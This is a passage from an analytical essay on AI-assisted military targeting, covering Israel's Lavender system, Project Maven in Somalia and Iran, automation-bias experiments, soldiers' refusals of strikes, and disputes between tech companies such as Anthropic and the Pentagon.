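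Less is known about what happened to people who rejected a nomination. B. described constant pressure to produce targets, with superiors shouting at officers for more. The Post reported that Unit 8200 had removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. Neither account shows that the army punished anyone for a rejection, but an officer might reasonably have expected rejections to be unwelcome.

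Checks on civilian harm could be just as cursory. The soldier told the Post that his unit had to use a program to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program used mobile phones to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a green light appeared and the case could go to a commander.

Besides missing anyone without a working phone, this method applies a district's average to a single building. Suppose a district has 1,000 residents and 200 have stayed, so occupancy is 20 per cent. If 40 of those who stayed are all the residents of one block of flats, the light for that block is green although the block is full, and a commander who sees only the colour cannot notice the error.

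The army replies that its rules require an officer to sign off every recommendation. It told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". A signature does not show that the review was real, because B. also gave his approval after 20 seconds. Testing the claim about accuracy would require figures for similar targets with and without the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes that the tools did more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

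### How many mistakes get through

The number of wrong approvals depends on the number of nominations (N), the share of them that are wrong (e) and the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch (c):

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

Abraham's sources gave an error rate of 10 per cent for Lavender. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without further investigation. With 37,000 nominations, the formula gives these results:

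| Share of mistakes caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 3,700 |
| 25 per cent | 2,775 |
| 50 per cent | 1,850 |
| 90 per cent | 370 |

According to B., officers caught fewer than half of the mistakes, because most involved phones that had passed from one man to another. At that rate, officers would have made more than 1,850 wrong approvals if they had processed the whole list.

These are not estimates of deaths. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and one of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army authorised sweeping use of Lavender after about two weeks, so at least one of the dates is probably imprecise. The formula also counts only people whom the software misidentified, and leaves out the families of those it identified correctly.

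The 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance could have made the result about three percentage points too high or too low. The cut-off matters more, because lowering it should have raised the error rate above the sample's. The staff also measured affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its military wing. One source asked whether someone who helped Hamas without drawing a salary would count.

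Producing target nominations faster makes the reviewer's job harder even if the software is as accurate as people. Suppose a staff reviews 1,000 nominations, 10 per cent of them wrong, and catches half of the mistakes, so it approves 50 bad targets. If software raises the number of nominations to 10,000 with the same error rate, reviewers have to catch 95 per cent of the mistakes to keep approving only 50 bad targets.

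### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Two experiments published in 2024 tested for it with military tasks, but used civilians instead of officers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI, while people with a little knowledge of the technology relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

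If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to a targeting system could make them worse reviewers than no introduction. It might give them enough confidence to use the software without teaching them when it fails. That would fit the soldier's description of poorly trained troops in Gaza, although those troops may have just been following orders.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 558 people in two experiments. Participants briefly saw pictures of people marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which one of them was and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. Before they made a final choice, a robot gave them advice that was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected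 by chance.

The participants could not look at the picture again and did not know the advice was random. Someone with only a vague memory has some reason to listen to a second opinion. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an analyst who can open a folder and compare several images. It is closer to the situation of an officer who has 20 seconds to review a name and a score.

Accepting every suggestion can be the best way to avoid mistakes. If Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time, an officer whose guesses were right 80 per cent of the time would make more mistakes by overruling it at every disagreement than by always accepting its answer. But an officer who always agrees catches none of its mistakes, so c is zero. Telling officers to be more sceptical would not be enough, because a reviewer can improve on an accurate machine only with information the machine did not have or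 a good idea of where it tends to go wrong.

There is less evidence about trained military personnel. The Air Force's DASH-2 experiment used military crews but did not test whether they would reject a wrong target.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Laboratory tasks cannot show how often real strikes go wrong. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for an effect in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The analysis appeared in November 2026 and uses records from Airwars, a group that tracks reports of civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its counts for the two years on either side of that date:

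| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

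The higher toll may be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily appear even if the risk per strike had not changed. A single very deadly strike could also move the average.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there. The rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Bot Mutiny also lists greater use of private contractors among the possible causes. The Intercept (2025) had earlier attributed a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the looser rules, and reported that counts of civilian casualties also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria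 and Yemen.

A rise across so many countries suggests the rules were the cause, but Maven was also in use in Iraq and Syria from December 2017, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two. The early models may have had little influence on strikes in Somalia, since troops there at first found them useless and disconnected them. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot check whether those strikes killed civilians more often.

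The counts are uncertain and depend heavily on whose investigations one accepts. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, puts the minimum number of civilians killed since 2007 at 91, counting only incidents that US forces had confirmed or where Airwars rated the reporting at least fair. US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths over the same period. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 for four of those years, so it probably includes weaker reports.

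Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they provide almost as little evidence that Maven increased harm. A Palantir spokesperson responded that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures for Somalia.

### The Barisha strike

A 2019 strike in Syria shows how an accurate detection can lead to a mistaken attack. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book about Maven, the system detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

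A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press when helicopters fired on them. The friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. A test of Maven's accuracy would have counted the detection as a success, so figures for object recognition are a poor guide to how often a system contributes to a wrongful strike. The alert gave the commander another decision to make during a raid, which was whether the people in the vehicle were hostile. Without it, his staff might not have noticed the vehicle, and the three men might have driven home.

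On another night the same alert could have saved American lives by revealing fighters on their way to the compound. Its value depends on whether someone can find out who is in the vehicle before the attack, and the software did not identify the occupants.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. The available information about the cause comes from leaks, satellite images and journalists' interviews with officials.

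The school building had once been part of a military base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated it from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. According to Just Security, officers there reportedly used the old data to produce coordinates without checking whether it was current.

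At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times article, reports that investigators identified the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures.

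Specialists could also have compared recent satellite images with older ones. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. Without that comparison, reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military, and could have approved the folder even after spending an hour on it.

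Accounts of AI's role have changed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* recounts that in March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". It also says that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

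In September, a Bloomberg investigation reported a larger role for AI. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the Pentagon's review named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline overstates the findings, since AI was one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

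These accounts could all be true, with people failing to update the label, the software turning it into a recommendation, and someone approving the result. 凤凰网 reports that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If staff relied on the software to catch old data and it was not designed to do so, nobody was checking whether the data was current.

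The pace of the war may have mattered less than it seems. Steve Feldstein, the Carnegie Endowment researcher, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review targets and that mistakes would follow. But if the school was among the targets that planners had prepared before the war, they had much longer to examine it, and a short review on 28 February would have been only the last of several missed chances to catch the error.

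The staff cuts are more relevant to what happens when people leave the process. Erfan describes the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians as "gutted". The sources do not suggest that AI replaced its employees, but the cuts left fewer people responsible for checking whether a target's database entry was still accurate, at a time when commanders were using software to attack more targets.

### The case that AI reduces error

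Human reviewers made fatal mistakes long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor recounts that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. AI will look worse in an assessment that compares it with a careful analyst who has all day than in one that compares it with the people who actually did the job.

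Software might have prevented the strike in Minab. It could compare every building on a target list with the latest satellite image and flag any with new fences or playgrounds. It could also search separate databases for notes such as the one from 2019. People often lack the time for these checks, and an analyst would need only a few minutes to rule out a false alarm.

But the military has to ask for software that does this. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely do. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing tasks can repeat those errors faster. A tool that generates targets and one that looks for reasons not to attack them could use the same images but have opposite effects on civilians.

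Supporters of Israel's systems make two further arguments. B. argues that a machine is calmer than a grieving soldier. This has some force, but it applies to the choice of names, and people still set the cut-off and the number of civilians they were willing to kill. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel research institute in Washington, told the Post that finding enemy forces faster would shorten wars and so reduce casualties. That depends on the enemy running out of forces before the army runs out of targets. In Iran, American commanders had mostly exhausted their target list by July, according to O'Connor, and the fighting was still going on in November.

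Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, supports the use of AI but told the Post that it had transformed the pace of targeting and not its quality. The published tests of Maven, in which human analysts outscored the software, are consistent with his view, although the tests are old. Maven's accuracy was below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. But those tests compared software working alone with people working alone, and an analyst who uses the software might do better than either.

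A real gain in accuracy could still leave civilians worse off. If software cuts the share of wrong nominations from 10 to 5 per cent but the army handles ten times as many nominations, the number of wrong approvals rises fivefold, assuming that reviewers catch the same share of errors. A commander who cares about the risk in each strike would call this an improvement, even though people living under the bombing would face more mistaken attacks.

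To find out which of these effects is larger, an army would have to record which strikes used AI and investigate what they hit. US Central Command told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether one strike that killed a civilian was among the 85 that an official had described as using AI. In Somalia, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 airstrikes there that year by 3 December. Without the command's estimates and assessments, anyone repeating Shabibi's comparison for those strikes will have to rely mainly on local reports.

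## Whether analysts could refuse, and what happened when they did

Most commanders want to know if a target is a mistake, so refusal matters when the commander wants the strike anyway. The clearest known case of an intelligence officer stopping such a strike by refusing is Israeli.

### The lieutenant who held back information

Two suicide bombers killed 23 people in Tel Aviv in January 2003. Israel National News reported that the government then told the army to list possible targets for retaliation. A lieutenant in Unit 8200, known publicly only as A., was supposed to supply intelligence for an air strike on one of them, a building used by the Palestinian party Fatah. He withheld the intelligence until it was too late, and the army abandoned the strike.

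Reports disagree about where the building was. McGreal (2003), in *Israeli officer tried for sabotaging raid*, puts it in Nablus, which fits Israel National News's description of a target in the northern West Bank. The Irish Times' *Israeli soldier foils attack on Palestinians* mentions only a Palestinian city. Levy (2014), in *Intel troops*, places it in the southern Gaza Strip. The location remains uncertain because McGreal and The Irish Times both relied on the Israeli newspaper Maariv, and Levy's sources were describing events from 11 years earlier.

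More importantly, the accounts disagree about what A. was ordered to find out. His colleagues told Maariv that he had to identify the building and find out how many people were likely to be in it during the attack. The army more often asked intelligence officers about particular people, so he concluded that it meant to kill whoever was inside. Levy's sources also said that he had to report when people were in the building, no matter who they were, so that the strike could go ahead. But the military's inquiry found that he was supposed to make sure the building was empty.

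If the inquiry was right, A. misunderstood an order meant to protect people. The other version is more plausible, because it appeared in the press within weeks and explains why an officer would risk prison. But it comes from people who sympathised with him, and the order itself is not public.

The unit's commander tried A., rejected his argument that the order was illegal and moved him to administrative work, but A. kept his rank. According to McGreal, soldiers usually went to jail for this offence, and support from junior officers apparently led to the lighter punishment. The military's chief lawyer also opened an inquiry into whether the order had been legal.

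Senior officers said A. should have taken his concerns to a superior, which would have given them time to assign someone else. His refusal probably worked because they did not realise in time that they needed a replacement.

The unit's commanders also argued that intelligence officers only provide information and do not decide what is legal. Israeli law, however, requires soldiers to disobey a "manifestly unlawful" order, one so plainly criminal that a black flag seems to fly above it. A court established this rule after border police massacred Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956.

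Unit 8200 taught the affair in all its training courses, using the inquiry's version of the order. Former members told Levy that instructors led trainees to conclude that no order in the unit could be manifestly unlawful. The unit required people to voice their concerns under a "personal duty to report", but one former member thought this duty sometimes served only to protect the unit from blame.

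Software has since taken over work similar to what the army wanted from A. If the planners in 2003 had had tools like "Where's Daddy?" and the software that counts civilians by their phones, they might not have needed A. to tell them when the building was occupied.

### The reservists' letters

In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 wrote to the prime minister and military commanders to say they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. The Los Angeles Times article *Israeli intelligence reservists decry treatment of Palestinians* reports that their refusal covered only work on the Palestinian territories.

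Much of what they told Levy was about surveillance. They had collected details of people's debts, illnesses and sexual orientation, which Israel could use to pressure those people into becoming informers. But some also objected to strikes. N., an Arabic translator, had complained in 2008 after the air force bombed a police parade and killed 89 policemen. An officer agreed to pass her complaint up the chain of command, but she never got an answer.

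Another signatory, R., had been avoiding reserve duty for some time by telling his commander that he had an exam or a trip abroad. His unit would have had no reason to record this as a refusal, so a count of known refusals would not include him.

The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians* reports that the unit's commander later expelled all 43. The army called the letter a publicity stunt by a small fringe. Other reservists from the unit published a counter-letter within hours, saying political refusal had no place in the army.

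There is no sign that the 2014 letter changed an operation. The 43 signatories said they had not taken part in that summer's war in Gaza, so they were not holding information that a strike needed. Estimates of the unit's size range from 5,000 to 10,000, so they made up less than 1 per cent of it. *Israeli Intelligence Veterans Refusal Letter*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, predicted that the public would pay less attention to the signatories than to pilots who refused, and doubted that Israel would collect intelligence less vigorously.

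Reservists protested again in April 2025, during the recent Gaza war, when about 250 from Unit 8200 backed a call by air force pilots to bring the hostages home, even if that meant changing how Israel fought the war. The text Levaton quotes in *250 reservists from IDF’s 8200 intel unit back pilots* contains no refusal to serve.

Two months later, 41 officers and reservists from military intelligence refused. In a letter reported in Polskie Radio's *Israeli intelligence officers refuse Gaza duty, call war ‘illegal’* (2025), they called the government's orders "clearly illegal" and said that some would refuse openly and others more quietly. Ynet's *Intelligence and cyber officers and soldiers in letter* quotes what appears to be the same letter, in which the signatories object to an "eternal war" at the hostages' expense.

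Neither report mentions a strike that the army cancelled or delayed as a result. The quieter refusals might have slowed some work without anyone outside the unit hearing about it. These letters, like the one in 2014, protested a whole policy, whereas A. had withheld one piece of information that was needed by a certain time for one strike.

### American objections in Syria

American analysts objected to particular strikes during the war against Islamic State. The targets came from Talon Anvil, a secret cell run by Delta Force, an elite army unit. The cell worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people. A New York Times investigation, which Stars and Stripes (2021) summarised, drew on four officials who had dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes.

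The officials said Air Force intelligence analysts sometimes argued with the cell over whether the people on the screen were fighters or children. Some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets. Members of the cell also occasionally refused to take part, and said the chain of command ignored the concerns they reported.

In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, said that analysts in the United States could call the cell on a secure phone and urge it to slow down, but the arguments usually ended with the cell making the decision. A pilot who refused at least kept that aircraft from dropping its bomb. Philipps does not identify any strike that an analyst stopped.

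In March 2017 the cell wanted to bomb a building in the Syrian farming village of Karama, which it believed was an Islamic State command centre. The drone crew and analysts saw no movement and picked up no enemy radio or phone signals, and they were inclined to wait a couple of hours. The cell ordered the strike anyway, and women and children stumbled out of the building. The team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured and reported it immediately. When reporters later gave US Central Command the date and place, it said the strike had never happened.

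Others had no chance to object beforehand. When a special operations task force called in a strike near the town of Baghuz in 2019, the Air Force command in Qatar did not know it was coming. Philipps says the strike appears to have killed as many as 70 women and children. The New York Times reported that an alarmed Air Force intelligence officer called over a lawyer after the bombs had fallen.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous officials, and several senior special operations officers denied a widespread pattern of carelessness. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed strikes, published a longer rebuttal in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argued that a senior commander always approved strikes or delegated that authority, and that the rules on self-defence could properly cover an enemy miles from the front. The rebuttal does not address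 the reports that analysts and pilots objected, so it gives no reason to doubt them, but outsiders can't check how often they objected.

Talon Anvil, a cell of about 20 people, chose its targets without Maven and, by Philipps's estimate, launched 80 to 90 per cent of the strikes in the air war. But it needed drone crews in Nevada and analysts in California to watch the footage, and they were among the people who saw what it was doing. If software takes over most of that watching, a similar cell could work with fewer outsiders seeing its strikes.

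### Warnings that commanders can ignore

An analyst can also influence a commander by warning of something the commander has missed. This is little use against a commander who has already decided to carry out an unlawful strike, but it can help one who wants to avoid a mistake. An analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab might have prevented the strike there if it had reached the main targeting database.

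In the Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, two former military leaders said the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could go straight to senior commanders. One person said that by 7 October 2023, 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier.

If the share of engineers rose from 30 to 60 per cent, the share of everyone else fell from 70 to 40 per cent. The number of analysts could still have stayed the same if the unit grew by 75 per cent. But the Post also reported that the unit had cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not focus on data mining, so some people probably left or changed jobs.

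Before the attack, an experienced analyst uncovered Hamas's plans for breaking through the border. The Post reported that she could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Two former senior commanders thought the focus on AI was a significant reason Israel was caught by surprise. Ben Caspit, an Israeli journalist writing a book about the unit, said "you can't replace the guy who screams, 'Listen, this is dangerous'".

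Another explanation is that the warning reached people who did not believe it. The New York Times reported that on 6 July 2023 a veteran Unit 8200 analyst, apparently the same woman, wrote to a group of intelligence experts about an exercise in which Hamas commandos had practised shooting down Israeli aircraft and taking over a kibbutz. She warned that the exercise closely followed the attack plan and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out. The army's Gaza division had decided that Hamas aspired to carry out the plan but was not yet able to.

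On this account, a meeting would have given the analyst more senior people to persuade, but they might have agreed with the division. Israeli intelligence had underestimated a threat long before it used AI. After the surprise attack that began the 1973 war, it set up a small department to argue against accepted assessments.

Both explanations could be partly right. The reorganisation may have made it harder for her to reach senior commanders, while officers lower down dismissed what she had written. The former commanders may also be inclined to blame changes they opposed. The case is reasonable evidence that the unit listened less to its analysts, but weak evidence that AI caused the failure.

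### The chance that somebody refuses

If each of n people independently has a chance p of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

chance of at least one refusal = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 86 per cent with 2,000 people and 2 per cent with 20. The table shows results for other values.

| Each person's chance of refusing | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
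|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 18 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 87 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |

Replacing 2,000 people with 20 may barely change the chance that someone refuses to take part in a strike, because most of the 2,000 people at the American air operations centre in 2003 had nothing to do with any particular strike. Its targeting cell had 25 people. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 2.5 per cent, hardly more than for 20 people. Nobody has measured how likely a person is to refuse.

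Even people who work on a strike may see only a small part of it. If only 50 of the 2,000 people knew enough to recognise an unlawful order, the chance of a refusal would be about 5 per cent.

People also do not decide independently, since a lawyer's approval, for example, can reassure everyone at once. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten nobody would refuse, and in the tenth each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one refusal falls to about 10 per cent with 2,000 people and stays just under 2 per cent with 20. The larger staff is now about five times as likely to include a refuser, instead of 43 times.

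This dependence can also make refusal more effective. In the tenth case, about 20 of the 2,000 people would refuse together. An organisation can replace one analyst in an hour, but 20 would be much harder to replace, particularly if they shared a rare skill such as knowing the local dialect.

A single refusal seldom stops a strike. If only one in ten does, p in the formula falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. The chance that somebody stops the strike is then 18 per cent with 2,000 fully informed people, 0.5 per cent with the 50 who knew enough, and 0.2 per cent with 20 fully informed people. A refusal like A.'s is much more likely to succeed than an argument over the phone, because the strike needed his information and time was short.

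Each of 20 people who saw the whole strike could feel more responsible for it than a clerk among thousands would. But to match the 86 per cent chance that at least one of 2,000 people refuses, each of the 20 would need a 9.5 per cent chance of refusing, 95 times the original 0.1 per cent. A commander can also more easily choose 20 people who are unlikely to object than 2,000.

### Why most analysts complied

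A sceptic could argue that analysts were never much of a check, so armies lose little by replacing them. The accounts of Levy's interviewees mostly support this. N. remembered applause and cries of joy when the air force confirmed a hit, and posters on the walls with dead targets crossed out. She once watched on a screen as a strike killed a child whom the team had mistaken for a suspect, then went back to work. "It wasn't my job there to ask questions," she said. Another signatory, also identified as A., said that nobody in the 2014 war had refused as the lieutenant did in 2003.

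People who disagreed with the unit's work often kept quiet. One of N.'s friends agreed completely with the 2014 letter but would not sign it, fearing it would harm their future career. Analysts can also use their discretion to increase the number of strikes. An Israeli officer, for example, added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because attacks had slowed.

The division of labour makes compliance easier. Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* describes an assembly line in which the intelligence officer only supplies information, the lawyer only approves the plan and the pilot only fires the missile. Each can feel that someone else is responsible. N. similarly complained that members of Unit 8200 told themselves they only passed on intelligence, while pilots told themselves they only followed orders.

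Distance from the victims may also affect whether people refuse. Bassok (2016) argues in *Missing in Action* that soldiers who refused to take part in past massacres often stressed that they had seen the victims directly. Legal approval can weaken this reaction, since an order that a lawyer has cleared looks lawful however repellent it is. The analysts who objected to strikes in Syria saw people only on video, so people can refuse without seeing victims directly. But an officer who receives a name and a score from Lavender sees even less than those analysts did. Automation could therefore reduce both the number of people involved and the chance that each remaining person would refuse.

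Open refusal was rare and usually failed. Analysts may still have had influence, because commanders may have avoided giving orders they expected their staff to resist, though how many orders they withheld for this reason is unknown. Unit 8200 evidently thought one refusal was serious enough to discuss in every training course.

Large staffs affect secrecy more than they affect refusal. Philipps learned about Talon Anvil because people in several countries had watched its strikes, and some of them went to the press after the military ignored their complaints. The formula suits disclosure better than refusal because one person is enough to reveal the information, and replacing that person does not make it secret again. Disclosure comes too late for the people already killed, but a commander who expects it may be more careful about the next strike. An army that cuts the number of people who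 see its strikes reduces its risk of exposure, even if none of them would have refused an order.

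## Engineers, companies and AI models that can now refuse

The lieutenant in Unit 8200 stopped a strike because he knew its purpose, the army needed his information immediately, and nobody replaced him in time. An army that gives analysts' tasks to software depends instead on the engineers and companies that supply it, and on which tasks the software will perform. Whether refusals by engineers, companies and AI models can make up for the loss of analysts' refusals also depends on what they know about a strike, how fast they can act, and how easily the army can replace them.

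### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018 The New York Times reported that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven. They objected to any work on warfare. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

Maven continued without Google. CSIS reports that Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner since. By May 2025, the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

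After its employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to supply its technology for the Pentagon's classified networks. The protesters had got what they asked for from Google, but stopping Maven would have required Palantir's employees to refuse as well.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing a vast archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their sources said officers had used the archive to research targets for air strikes in Gaza. By then, some Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year.

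Seven weeks later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but it kept the rest of the Israeli military as a customer.

The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the archive out of Microsoft's European data centres within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the surveillance hardly paused. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data, out of respect for customers' privacy. An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that Microsoft's technology was used to harm people in Gaza. The company acted only after journalists told it what its customer was doing, about three years after the archive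 came into use.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

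Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company three days to agree to lift its limits on how the military could use Claude. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

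The two limits barely restricted targeting. Maven leaves the formal decision to a person, so Anthropic's terms allowed staff to use Claude to search reports or help prepare a strike. Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that when the war with Iran began the day after the ban, Central Command was still using Claude, which was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove quickly. The strike on the school in Minab could still have gone ahead even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits.

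Replacing Claude took months because no other company's model was ready on the classified networks. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, then signed agreements to supply theirs. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If "months ago" means at least two months, the move took less than five.

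Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was Anthropic's main opponent in the negotiations, so his account is weak evidence of the models' quality. The Pentagon's move away from Claude is better established. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer as saying that the switch had no operational impact.

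### What the courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. The older law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism.

The broader definition in the second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to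 accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the court to agree to the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

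Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to put Claude back into Maven, because Lin's order leaves it free to choose its suppliers. The litigation matters more for what it shows about how much money a company can lose by refusing. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A company considering a refusal now has to weigh the possible loss of other customers as well as the contract in dispute.

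### How suppliers compare with analysts

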